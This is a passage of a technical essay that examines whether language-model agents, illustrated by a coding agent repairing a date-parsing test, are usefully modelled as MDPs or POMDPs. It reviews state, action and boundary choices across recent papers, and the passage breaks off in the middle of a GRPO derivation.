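# Whether language-model agents are usefully described as sequential decision problems

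## Tool-using agents and the language of sequential decisions

A large language model reads text and produces more text. A tool-using agent is such a model run in a loop. The model writes a request for an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. An ordinary program, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The loop continues until the model stops requesting actions or something else stops it. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on nearly the same definition: a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. He had long avoided the term and had crowdsourced 211 definitions of it.

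In a sequential decision problem, an agent makes a series of choices, each choice changes the situation in which the next is made, and success depends on the whole sequence. Operations researchers developed mathematical models of such problems, and the two standard ones are the Markov decision process (MDP) and the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Technical papers on language-model agents now routinely begin by describing the agent's task as one or the other. It is not obvious how useful this description is, and judging that requires the definitions and an actual agent to apply them to.

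### A coding agent and a failing test

*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its training method with a software repository of 242 tests, where only a date-parsing test fails and an agent must fix it without breaking the rest. In the example below, the agent has the tools from *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025): ordinary shell commands, search and file-opening tools, an edit command that replaces a range of lines, and a submit command that ends the run. The details of the run are invented but realistic.

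Before the first turn, the harness sends the model its standing instructions, a description of the tools, and the text of the issue, which is that the function parse() raises an error on "March 2024" because the string contains no day. A turn here means one complete model output, including any reasoning and tool calls, followed by the environment's response.

In the first turn, the model writes a sentence of reasoning and a command that runs the failing test. The harness runs the command and returns the error message, which points to the file where parse() is defined. In the second turn, the model reads the instructions, the issue, its own first output and the error message, then writes a command to open that file. The harness returns forty lines of code. In the third turn, the model writes an edit that makes parse() return a record of year, month and day instead of a proper date, with the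 day left blank when the string has none. The harness prints the changed file. In the fourth turn, the model reruns the test, which happens to check only the month, and the test passes.

At every turn the model reads everything that came before, plus the latest result. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding harness Codex does this. Codex appends each tool result to the prompt, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, and the loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of calling a tool. (Bolin uses "turn" more broadly, to mean this whole loop.) The text cannot grow forever, because a model can read only a limited amount at once.

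If the agent submitted now, it would fail, because its edit broke three other functions that call parse() and do arithmetic on the date it returns. Nothing the model has read so far shows this. An edit that filled in the first of the month when the day was missing would have passed all 242 tests. In an illustration by Ge and colleagues, an agent that reasons only about the failing test submits the harmful kind of edit, and so does an agent that also remembers its past steps. An agent that predicts what each edit will do before making it chooses the default value. A simpler remedy is to use a fifth turn to run the full test suite before submitting.

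### States, actions and rewards

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), which many agent papers still cite for these definitions, describes an MDP by four components: a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T* and a reward function *R*. *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability of reaching state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and *R*(*s*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward for taking that action in that state.

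The process is Markov if, given the current state and action, earlier states don't help predict the next state or the reward. A repository has this property to a good approximation, because whether a test passes depends on the current files, not on the order in which someone edited them.

The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over the run, and the total is usually calculated in one of two ways. With a finite horizon, the agent has *k* steps and the rewards are summed. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*, which is equivalent to the run ending after each step with probability 1 − γ. With a finite horizon, the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, usually depends on how many steps remain. For example, a coding agent with one turn left should submit whatever it has, while one with thirty turns left has time to run more tests.

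All this assumes that the agent sees the state, but the coding agent sees only printouts. A POMDP therefore adds a set of possible observations and an observation function *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*), which gives the probability of observing *o* when action *a* has led to state *s′*. The history is the full record of observations and actions so far, and a policy can depend only on that record or on something computed from it. A policy that depended only on the latest observation would do badly because, as Kaelbling and colleagues put it for a robot in a building, it would perform the same action in every place that looks the same. Likewise, the coding agent sees "The test passes" after both the harmful edit and the good one.

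They also stress that the framework does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, which matters a good deal for agents. Running the full test suite, for example, repairs nothing and earns no reward in itself. It is valuable only because it allows better choices afterwards, and its value can be calculated in the same way as the value of an edit.

### The belief state

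The belief state *b* assigns to each possible hidden state the probability that the evidence so far supports. Suppose the agent holds belief *b*, takes action *a* and observes *o*. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

*b′*(*s′*) = *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) × Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *b*(*s*) ÷ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

The sum gives the probability that the action leads to each candidate state, averaged over all the states the agent might have been in. The factor *O* then reweights each candidate by how likely the observation would be in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add to one.

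Kaelbling and colleagues work through a corridor of four cells in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. An attempt to move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west; a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three non-goal cells. After it tries to move east and does not see the goal, its belief over the four cells is 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it tries a second time and still does not see the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. Although the agent received the same observation both times, it now has good reason to think it is in the fourth cell.

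The coding agent's case is similar. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that after the fourth turn the evidence supports a 40% chance that the edit has broken something elsewhere. Rerunning the date test doesn't change that figure, because the test passes either way. Running one neighbouring module's tests can change it. If those tests would catch a break half the time and they all pass, the chance of a break falls to (0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1), or 25%. Running the full suite would show whether the edit broke anything. With a reward of 1 for a working repair and 0 otherwise, submitting straight after the fourth turn gives an average reward of 0.6. Running the full suite first gives an average close to 1, provided the agent can fix what the suite finds and has enough turns to do it.

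An agent can act on its belief alone because future rewards depend only on the present state and on what the agent does next. The past matters only for what it reveals about the present state, and a correctly computed belief already contains all of that. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Two agents with different histories but the same belief can therefore expect the same rewards from any given plan, and neither would gain from rereading its log. The beliefs are the states of an MDP in which the reward for an action is the average of *R*(*s*, *a*) weighted by *b*. An optimal policy for that MDP, combined with a correct belief update, is optimal for the original problem.

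A correct update requires *T* and *O*, and nobody has written those down for a software repository. Even with both, an exact solution is usually out of reach. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which adds an explicit belief tracker to a language model, repeats the standard results that exact solution is PSPACE-hard for a finite horizon, and so impractical beyond small cases, and undecidable for an infinite one. A policy can also use something other than a belief. In its section on partially observable decision processes, the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* lists two alternatives: a policy on the full history, whose size grows exponentially with the history's length, and a search for a controller that selects what to remember. A language-model agent of the kind described above uses the full history, with a neural network in place of the impossibly large table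 that such a policy would otherwise need.

### The symbols on the coding agent

Golubev and colleagues modeled their coding agent as a POMDP, and most of the assignments below follow theirs. Other papers make some of these assignments differently, especially in what counts as the state.

| Part of the POMDP | In the coding agent |
|---|---|
| States *S* | The whole software environment: file system, source code, running processes |
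| Actions *A* | The text the model writes in a turn, with its reasoning and its command |
| Transition function *T* | What a command does to files and processes; close to certain for an edit |
| Reward *R* | 1 if the final patch passes the validation tests, 0 if not, and 0 for every turn before the end |
| Horizon or discount | A cap of 40 turns, later 80; no discounting in the sum of rewards |
| Observation function *O* | What the terminal prints in a given state: output, error messages, exit code |
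| History *h* | The issue text, then every command and every output |
| Policy π | The model, which gives each possible action a probability, built up token by token |
| Belief state *b* | Nothing in the program stores one |

Golubev and colleagues had to do extra work to make some of these rows accurate. Tests that pass on one run and fail on the next would make the reward noisy, so they ran the tests 50 times and discarded every task with inconsistent results. They also subtracted a penalty for long runs during training, so the agent's actual reward differed slightly from the one in the table. Unlike the others, the last row is blank. If the agent has a belief, it is somewhere in the model's internal activity or in the reasoning it writes out.

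### How common the description is

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than five hundred works on training agents by reward and uses the formalism to distinguish this training from ordinary reward-based training of a language model. It describes ordinary training as a degenerate MDP with a horizon of one, since the episode ends once the model has answered a prompt and received a score. It describes agent training as a POMDP that runs over many steps. Here the label at least separates two activities that do differ.

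*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) makes heavier use of the formalism. It aims to estimate how well a new agent would do from the logged runs of older ones, without running the new agent on a live website. Written as a POMDP, the probability of a run splits into the agent's part and the environment's part. The environment's part is unknown, but it cancels out when two agents are compared on the same run, leaving a product of ratios between their action probabilities. Liu and colleagues point out that this product varies too much on long runs to be of much practical use, and they train a simulator of the environment instead. Even so, the POMDP notation made it possible to work out that the environment's part cancels.

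Other papers use the formalism more loosely. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes its tasks as POMDPs but defines the agent's policy as a choice made given the state, which an agent in a POMDP cannot see. This error is harmless because the training code feeds the model the running conversation instead. But if the definition could be wrong without affecting training, the formalism probably did not guide the design.

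### Three claims in one sentence

"A coding agent is a POMDP" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often passes as evidence for another.

Describing a language-model agent as a sequential decision problem can mean that its task can be written as a POMDP. The table above specifies most of the POMDP for the test repair. This claim is about the task alone, because a program that typed random commands into the same terminal would face the same POMDP.

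Describing a language-model agent as a sequential decision problem can mean that the agent behaves like a good solver of the POMDP. Such an agent would in effect keep track of what it doesn't know, check when a check is worth using a turn, and submit when further work is no longer worthwhile. The agent that submits after its fourth turn doesn't fit this description, though its task still fits the formalism. The theory defines optimal behaviour but gives no reason to expect that a network trained on text, and then on test results, will come close to it.

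A description can also be useful because it helps people predict what agents will do or build better ones. It can do this even when agents solve decision problems poorly, since a standard for good decisions helps people find where agents go wrong. But if everything people know about improving agents came from elsewhere, the description can fail to be useful in this sense even when the agents are excellent.

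The work of Golubev and colleagues shows how easily evidence for a training method can be mistaken for evidence for the POMDP formalism. They set up the POMDP carefully, trained a 72-billion-parameter open model in the loop, and raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, from 11% to 39%. This is good evidence that training on whole multi-turn runs works, but much weaker evidence for the formalism, because their learning rule doesn't use the hidden state, the observation function or the belief. The rule compares each run's reward with the average over ten runs at the same task and gives every token in the run the same credit.

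### Three tests of usefulness

It is the claim about usefulness that needs testing, and three tests of it recur from here on.

If the formalism fits a real agent, two competent engineers looking at the same running system should be able to identify the same state, actions and reward, and to say what, if anything, plays the role of the belief. It is not enough that the symbols can be assigned to parts of the system in some way.

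A description of an agent is useful only if some behaviour would count against it. If every conceivable log of commands and outputs fits some POMDP and some policy, then calling the agent a POMDP doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

The fair way to test whether a change derived from the description makes an agent better is to compare it with the same agent, given the same training, without that change. Ge and colleagues trained an agent to write what they call a belief state before every action, and rewarded forecasts that execution confirmed. Their 32-billion-parameter model went from 25.0% to 57.2% on SWE-bench Verified, but the more relevant result is that it finished 6.2% above a matched baseline that had reinforcement learning without the written belief. The agent writes a one-sentence summary, a forecast of whether the next check will pass and the command exit cleanly, and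 a mark for whether to trust that forecast. This is not a probability distribution over states of the repository. The gain may come partly from POMDP theory, or it may come more from the general habit of predicting a result before looking at it.

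## What to count as the state, the action and the agent

To describe the coding agent's work as a decision problem, we have to define the state and what counts as one action. Golubev and colleagues took the software environment as the state and a whole turn's output as the action. Other researchers take the text the model reads as the state, and some take a single token (the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step) as the action. The table below applies these definitions to the repair of parse(), including the fifth turn, in which the agent runs the full test suite. It assumes, for illustration, that the model writes 200 tokens a turn.

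| | Token level | Turn level | Hidden world |
|---|---|---|---|
| State after the fourth turn | All the text so far | All the text so far | The files and running processes, including three functions that no longer work |
| One action | One token | Everything the model writes in a turn | Everything the model writes in a turn |
| Decisions in the run | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Hidden from the policy | Nothing | Nothing | The state |

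### One token at a time

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the token-level MDP as a tuple (*S*, *A*, *f*, *r*, ρ₀). A state is the prompt plus every token generated so far, and an action is one token from the model's vocabulary. The transition function *f* appends the chosen token to the text, *r* is the reward, and ρ₀ is the distribution of prompts. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker.

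This mapping suits language models because they assign a probability to every possible next token, so the policy can be computed exactly. Rafailov and colleagues used it to reinterpret direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as one choice. They showed that in the token-level MDP, the same method can give separate credit to individual tokens.

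For an agent, the main drawback of treating each token as an action is the number of decisions. At 200 tokens a turn, a run that reached Golubev and colleagues' cap of 40 turns would contain 8,000. Each is a choice among a very large number of tokens. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives Llama 3's vocabulary size as 128,000. If the final patch fails, the training method has to identify which tokens caused the failure, although many, such as the closing quotation mark around a file name, had no plausible alternative. Most tokens also have no effect on the repository, because nothing runs until the model has finished its command.

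The effect of the discount factor also depends on whether a step is a turn or a token. Yang and colleagues report that it is nearly always 1 in language-model training, and that a lower value would favour shorter outputs. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the end, the five-turn repair is worth 0.96 at the start if each turn is one step, but about 0.00004 if each token is.

### One turn at a time

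In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train coding agents using a turn-level MDP, {*S*, *O*, *A*, *T*, ℙ, *r*}. The state at turn *t* is the initial prompt followed by *t* − 1 pairs of an action and its output. An action is a complete response that calls a tool, *O* is the set of possible tool outputs and ℙ is the transition function. *T* is the maximum number of turns, which is 20 when collecting training runs and 50 when testing. The reward *r* is 1 if the final patch passes the tests and 0 otherwise.

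Counting each turn as one action, instead of each token, leaves far fewer decisions but gives each one far more options. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 200 tokens a turn, the model chooses among as many as 128,000^200 strings. No algorithm can compare them all, so a method has to sample a few. Huang and colleagues have the model propose several next actions, which a second model scores against written criteria, such as whether the action would yield useful information. The harness then runs only the highest-scoring action.

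The second model has to score the candidate actions without seeing their results. Huang and colleagues explain that getting those results would mean maintaining several environments at once, which takes too many resources to do at every turn. Most of those resources would go to copying the repository, which does not appear in their tuple. If the text were the whole state, trying each candidate would only require a copy of the text, which takes almost no resources to make.

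Treating the text as the state has the practical advantage that the harness can log the state in full and the policy reads it directly, so there is no need for a belief state. But two runs almost never reach the same state. If one agent opens the file before running the failing test and another opens it afterwards, their states differ for the rest of the run, even if their repositories are identical.

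### The repository as the state

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) keeps the text and the world apart. It models an agent as a POMDP with environment states *S*, actions *A*, observations *O*, a distribution μ over tasks, a reward *r*, and separate rules *P*ₛ and *P*ₒ for how the state changes and what the agent sees. Each turn then has three steps, where ~ means "is drawn from":

*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *h*ₜ₋₁)

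*s*ₜ ~ *P*ₛ(· | *s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ)

*o*ₜ ~ *P*ₒ(· | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The model uses the history *h* to choose an action and never reads the state *s*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the harness adds the resulting observation to the history. The reward depends on the last action and the final state, which suits the coding agent because the validation tests run on its files, not on its log.

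This notation separates a turn's effects on *s* from its effects on *h*. When the coding agent edits parse(), the edit breaks three functions in *s* but adds only the command and a printout of the changed file to *h*. When the model writes a sentence of reasoning, it extends *h* and leaves *s* unchanged. If the text is treated as the state, the edit and the reasoning both only make the state longer.

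The notation also identifies what someone must save to resume a run. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* calls the pair (*h*ₜ, *s*ₜ) a rollout snapshot, and its training method needs both halves. A weaker "student" model starts a task, a stronger "teacher" model takes over partway through, and the student then trains on what the teacher did. A teacher that received only the text would read about edits that were missing from its copy of the repository. Training on takeovers gives the student examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, which complete teacher runs do not. On a set of command-line coding tasks, takeovers of a few turns beat the best result from training on complete teacher runs and used an estimated 83% less teacher computation.

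The gain is evidence for short takeovers, an idea from earlier work on imitation learning, rather than for the POMDP itself. The POMDP notation does record a requirement of the method here that the turn-level tuple leaves out, but nobody has written down *P*ₛ or *P*ₒ for a repository.

### Whether the transition is deterministic

Yang and colleagues call the transitions of the token-level MDP "entirely deterministic" and place all the randomness in the policy. This is correct for a model that answers a prompt without tools, because the text so far and the token the model chooses determine the next state.

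Huang and colleagues say the same about an agent with tools. They call ℙ deterministic because the next state is the old text with the new action and the tool's output appended. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use the same rule in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* and write it as *T*: *S* × *A* × *O* → *S*. The problem is easier to see in this version, because the transition function of an MDP takes only a state and an action, while *T* also takes the tool's output, which the model does not choose. Appending a known output is deterministic, but an agent deciding whether to run a command does not yet know the output.

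To recover a proper transition function, one has to treat the output as something the environment draws:

Pr(next text = *s*ₜ + *a*ₜ + *o* | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = Pr(*o* | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The transition is therefore exactly as random as the tool's output is, given the text so far.

Suppose the coding agent runs the full suite after its fourth turn, when the evidence supports a 40% chance that its edit broke something. In the hidden-world mapping, this step can be deterministic. The files already contain the broken functions and the suite will report them, so the agent is uncertain only about what the repository currently contains. In the turn-level mapping, the same command leads to a text that ends in failures with probability 0.4 and one that ends in passes with probability 0.6, so the uncertainty is now about the next state. Real randomness, such as a test that depends on timing or a website that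 changes between visits, adds uncertainty about the next state in either mapping.

The claim of determinism could still hold for some agents. If the prompt identifies one repository, and every command in it always gives the same output, the text and the next command together determine the result, even though the agent doesn't know what it will be. Golubev and colleagues brought their tasks closer to this condition by discarding those with inconsistent test results. But this kind of determinism is a property of the environment and has to be checked, since it doesn't follow from the harness appending text.

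The rule also assumes that the harness keeps everything, but Yang and colleagues list methods that replace past turns with a summary. If a model writes that summary by sampling, the next text is random even when the tool's output is known.

The assumption can matter in a second version of Huang and colleagues' own method, where the scoring model compares stretches of several turns. As written, the pseudocode runs each candidate stretch, picks the best one, and then executes its actions again. The later actions in that stretch were responses to the outputs from the first execution, so they may no longer make sense if the tools return something different the second time.

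Determinism matters in the mathematics of Rafailov and colleagues too. They show that the total reward of a response can be written as

Σ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = *V*\*(*s*₀) + Σ β log [π\*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) ÷ π_ref(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)]

Here *V*\*(*s*₀) is the value of the prompt, π\* is the optimal policy, π_ref is a reference model, and β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to that reference. Two responses to the same prompt share *V*\*(*s*₀), so it cancels when they are compared, and training never has to estimate it. The derivation subtracts the value of the next state at each step, and that value cancels against a matching term at the following step.

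The cancellation is exact only because the next state is certain. When a tool's output is random, the term to subtract is the *expected* value of the next state, so each tool call leaves a difference between the actual and expected values. This difference is due to luck in the tool's output, which usually varies between runs of the same task. If a download times out in one run and succeeds in another, training with the unchanged formula credits the second run's tokens for a success that was due to the network connection.

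### Where the agent ends

None of this settles whether the harness is part of the agent or part of its environment. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, include it in the agent. They write the policy as

π_overall(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) = *f*(π_LLM(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ), π_scaffold(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ))

They call the harness the "scaffold". It handles prompting, memory and the routing of tool calls, while the tools themselves belong to the environment. Since they give no general rule for *f*, the equation is more useful for showing which part does what than for calculating anything.

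Ríos-García and colleagues used this division to ask which component matters more. They paired each of three models from 2024 and 2025 with two scaffolds, in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. They then fitted a statistical model of success, in which the language model's reasoning ability, estimated from separate test questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that the language model determines performance and the scaffold contributes little.

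That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. In one scaffold the model wrote its reasoning and tool calls as a single stream of text, and in the other it made tool calls in a structured format. The surrounding program was otherwise the same, so the 1.5% is the effect of switching between two quite similar harnesses. A harness that ran the full test suite before accepting a submission could make a much larger difference to the coding agent.

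*Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for training existing agents. It uses "agent" for any software that calls a language model, but counts only the model as the policy. The state is a snapshot of the running program, including its variables and its current position in the code. The prompt is the part of that snapshot that the model receives. In the paper's example, a question-answering program has four main variables: the user's question, a search query, the retrieved passages and the answer. When the model writes the query, it receives only the question.

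On this view, the harness determines what the model observes, so information the harness has can be hidden from the model. For example, the coding agent's harness counts turns to enforce the cap. If it leaves the count out of the prompt, the number of turns remaining is a hidden part of the state, and the best time to submit depends on it.

The narrow boundary has a practical benefit for training. Luo and colleagues split each run into one record per model call, containing the input, the output and a reward. The training code doesn't depend on how the harness built the input, so the harness can summarise earlier steps or give the model a new role halfway through a run. This is harder with methods that join the whole run into one long text. Luo and colleagues credit the MDP formulation for this flexibility, and the idea of splitting a run into transitions does come from it. However, their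 records omit the next state and give every call the run's final reward, so the data closely resemble those of a contextual bandit, a one-step choice problem.

Mehta and Bianconi argue in *Think of LLM Applications as POMDPs* that the agent consists only of the application's calls to language models, and that all the remaining code belongs to the environment. They argue against ordinary engineering usage, in which the agent is often the whole application. Their boundary divides what this section has called the harness. They define each call as a function from the application's variables to a parsed output, so the template that turns those variables into a prompt is part of the policy, while the code that decides when to make the call is part of the environment.

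Mehta and Bianconi therefore recommend logging the variables as well as the finished prompts, so that old runs remain usable after somebody rewrites the template. This is sensible advice, though they are not neutral, since they build software around this design. They also leave the state space undefined, arguing that nobody ever observes it. Without a defined *S*, the transition and observation functions have no exact meaning either.

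The choice of boundary between agent and environment can change which of them a failure is attributed to. Suppose the harness shows the coding agent only the first fifty lines of any output, and the full suite's failures appear on line sixty. If the harness is part of the environment, the agent never received the evidence, so submitting may have been reasonable, and removing the limit makes the problem easier. If the harness is part of the agent, the agent received the evidence and discarded it, and removing the limit improves the agent.

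Where to draw the boundary between agent and environment depends on the purpose. Training usually changes only the model's weights, so it makes sense to treat everything else as environment. A benchmark that compares complete coding products has to count the harness as part of the agent, because otherwise the products would face different problems. Engineers can therefore agree on the state and the actions only after they agree on the boundary, which is harder to settle when agents keep their own notes or start subagents.

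The boundary between the policy and its input is also open to question. *The Policy Picks the Policy*, a practitioner's essay by noise2signal, observes that examples or a role in the prompt can change how a model behaves while its weights stay the same. One could then say that each context selects a different policy, and that the model helps select its next policy because it writes part of its own context. As noise2signal concedes, one fixed policy with a longer input describes the same facts. That description is simpler, and any history-dependent policy already behaves differently after different histories.

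### Labels and formulas that disagree

Some papers describe their problem as a POMDP but then write formulas for something else. Xi and colleagues define a policy that reads the state, which the agent is not supposed to see. Their tuple also includes a set of observations and a transition function that gives the next state, but no observation function to connect a state to what the agent sees in it.

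Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) depart further from the POMDP label in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*. They introduce their tasks as POMDPs but then write *o*₂ = *T*(*o*₁, *a*₁), which makes the next observation a function of the last observation and the action. Their policy reads only the goal and the current observation. Taken literally, the equation describes an MDP whose states are the observations, and it is generally false in a partially observable task. In one of their environments, a household robot receives a description of its immediate surroundings. When the robot moves to another room, the next description depends on the house, not just on the previous description. Similarly, if the coding agent sees "The test passes" and runs the full suite, the result depends on which edit it made. Szot and colleagues say that they omit some elements for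 brevity, which explains why the hidden state is missing but not why the transition function maps between observations.

Other discrepancies are only in terminology. Ríos-García and colleagues describe a kind of POMDP whose policy reads a "state", but they define this state as the task prompt plus the conversation history. Calling it a "history" instead would make the policy correct for a POMDP. Luo and colleagues call their formulation an MDP in some places and a POMDP in others, and call the model's input first the state and later an observation. They too omit the observation function from their tuple, although their text explains that the input is the visible part of the state. Ma and colleagues define an action as a whole response, but treat it as a single token when they explain why training data quickly become outdated.

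These examples suggest that the label often adds nothing to the method. Szot and colleagues could delete the words "partially observable" without changing their algorithm or results. The label may also mislead readers into expecting the method to track a hidden state.

One could reply that a method depends on its code, so a careless preliminary section need not affect it. Szot and colleagues have the model write a short strategy before each action, and they sample the strategy with more randomness than the action so that training explores different approaches to a task instead of different wordings of the same one. On their coding problems, the trained agent succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 64% for the best competing training method. The original model solved only 69% of the problems even once in 2,048 attempts. Xi and colleagues report an average gain of 33.65 points for the open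 models they trained, and Ma and colleagues report a 46% improvement over standard training on a search task.

There is also a mathematical reason why the errors did no damage. All three groups train with policy gradients, which raise the probability of outputs from runs that scored well. Only the policy's part of a run's probability depends on the weights, so the environment's part drops out of the gradient, much as it does when Liu and colleagues compare two agents on the same run. This holds whether the model's input is the real state, the full history or only the latest observation. The transition function written in a paper therefore has no effect on the weights, whether or not it is correct.

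Some methods lack the protection. Rafailov and colleagues' equation uses the transition function directly, and a method that restarts runs partway through needs the right state to restart from. A method that estimates the value of each state can go wrong if it relies on an observation that several states share.

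## Whether the description has any content

The wrong formulas in the previous section were harmless because the training methods never used them. A sceptic can go further and argue that, if the state is defined broadly enough, no such formula can be wrong about any agent. It is then hard to see what anyone could learn from the description.

### The charge of emptiness

Take any process in which something acts and gets results, such as a coding agent at work or a person filling in a tax form. Define the state after turn *t* as the complete record so far:

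*s*ₜ = (*o*₀, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

If the state is defined as the full history, the current state contains every earlier state, so the Markov property holds for every process and no log could show a violation. Pernot and Retault (2026) mention this definition in a footnote to *Drowning in Routine* as the standard way to turn a POMDP into an MDP.

If the state is the full record of a run, it never recurs within that run, because each turn makes the record longer. Two runs share a state only until their records diverge. This rules out the usual check on a proposed state, which is to compare separate visits to it and see whether the same action has the same range of results. Engineers could restart a coding agent many times from one saved record and count the outcomes, but the counts would apply only to that record.

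The reward can also be chosen to fit any behavior. Suppose a coding agent deletes the repository and submits. If the reward is 1 for doing exactly that and 0 for anything else, the agent behaved optimally. When neither the state nor the reward is fixed, every possible log is consistent with an optimal agent in some MDP, so the description predicts nothing.

These steps are sound, but they show only that an MDP is empty until somebody specifies its components, just as Newton's second law is empty until somebody specifies the forces. Whether the charge of emptiness applies to actual research depends on what researchers specify.

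### What users of the formalism commit themselves to

An MDP or POMDP description of an agent can be wrong if it assumes a state smaller than the whole record, a specific hidden structure, a specific reward, or nearly optimal behaviour.

If the state of the test repair is the current files and running processes, the same commands must give the same outputs however the agent reached them. A test that depends on the time of day would refute this. Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, train a policy that uses a smaller state. Their agent chooses each action from its current subtask, a short running summary and the latest observation, without reading the full history. If this left out something important, the agent should do worse than agents that read everything. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household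 tasks in text, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 97% of unseen tasks, against 77% for the best competing method. However, a separate model wrote the subtasks and summaries in the training examples, so some of the gain may come from those annotations.

A hidden state is easiest to specify in an artificial world. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, generated text-adventure games with a chosen number of rooms and objects, so they knew what the hidden state contained and could vary it. After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 88% of the basic games, 68% of games with four times as many rooms, and 54% of games with four times as many objects. The definition of a POMDP doesn't predict that adding objects makes games harder than adding rooms does, but the comparison required specifying what the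 state contains. For software repairs, they had no list of the state's contents, so they measured difficulty by the length of the correct patch and the number of tests. Their formulas replace the hidden state with the observation "for simplicity".

Nearly everyone states a reward, usually 1 if the final answer or patch passes a check. Zhang and colleagues also allow smaller rewards for progress along the way. Either reward rules out the trick above, because an agent that deletes the repository scores 0.

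Hardly anyone assumes that the agent is close to optimal, since people train agents because they fall short. Without that assumption, the other commitments describe the task but not how the agent will behave. The typical author therefore states a reward and names a hidden state that the method never uses, but predicts nothing about what the agent will do.

### The argument of *RL in Name Only?*

A more specific objection concerns how researchers train language models by reward. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that two assumptions leave the model nothing sequential to learn. They criticize the training of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write one long answer to a problem without using tools.

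One option is to assume the token-level MDP described earlier, in which the state is the text so far. The model's choice of token then fixes the next state, whereas a robot has to find out where its move has taken it.

The other assumption is that credit is spread evenly over all the tokens. The reward arrives only at the end, when a verifier (a program that checks the answer) returns 1 or 0. The training method then gives a comma as much credit as the token that determined the answer.

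Samineni and colleagues conclude that these assumptions reduce the MDP to a contextual bandit. The prompt is the context, the complete response is a single action chosen from a very large set, and the verifier's result is the reward. Producing the response one token at a time only constructs that action, because the model receives no information during generation that it could not have computed from the prompt.

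### From GRPO to filtered fine-tuning

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of *G* responses to the same question, and the verifier gives each a reward *r*. The method then calculates an advantage for response *i*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

*Â*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward in the group) ÷ (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

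If one response out of five is correct, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The correct response has an advantage of 2 and each incorrect one has −0.5. Training then increases the average value of

(1 ÷ *G*) Σᵢ (1 ÷ |*o*ᵢ|) Σₜ [min(*w*ᵢₜ *Â*ᵢ, clip(*w*ᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *Â*ᵢ) − β KL]

Here |*o*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in response *i*. The ratio *w*ᵢₜ is the updated model's probability for token *t* divided by the probability it had when the model generated the response. The clip function keeps this ratio within a narrow band around 1, so no single update changes the model too much. KL is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and β sets its strength.

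Samineni and colleagues simplify this expression in five steps:

1. They delete the KL penalty, because earlier studies found that it has little effect once clipping keeps the updates small.
2. They assume that every ratio stays inside the band, so clipping never acts.
3. They move *Â*ᵢ in front of the sum over tokens, because it is the same for every token in a response.
4. They separate correct responses from incorrect ones. With rewards of 1 and 0, all correct responses to a question share one positive advantage, *Â*⁺, and all incorrect ones share one negative advantage, *Â*⁻.
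5. They take the gradient, which is the direction in which training changes the weights.

Apart from the factor 1 ÷ *G*, the result is

*Â*⁺ Σ_correct (1 ÷ |*o*ᵢ|) Σₜ *w*ᵢₜ ∇log π(*o*ᵢₜ) + *Â*⁻ Σ_incorrect (1 ÷ |*o*ᵢ|) Σₜ *w*ᵢₜ ∇log π(*o*ᵢₜ)

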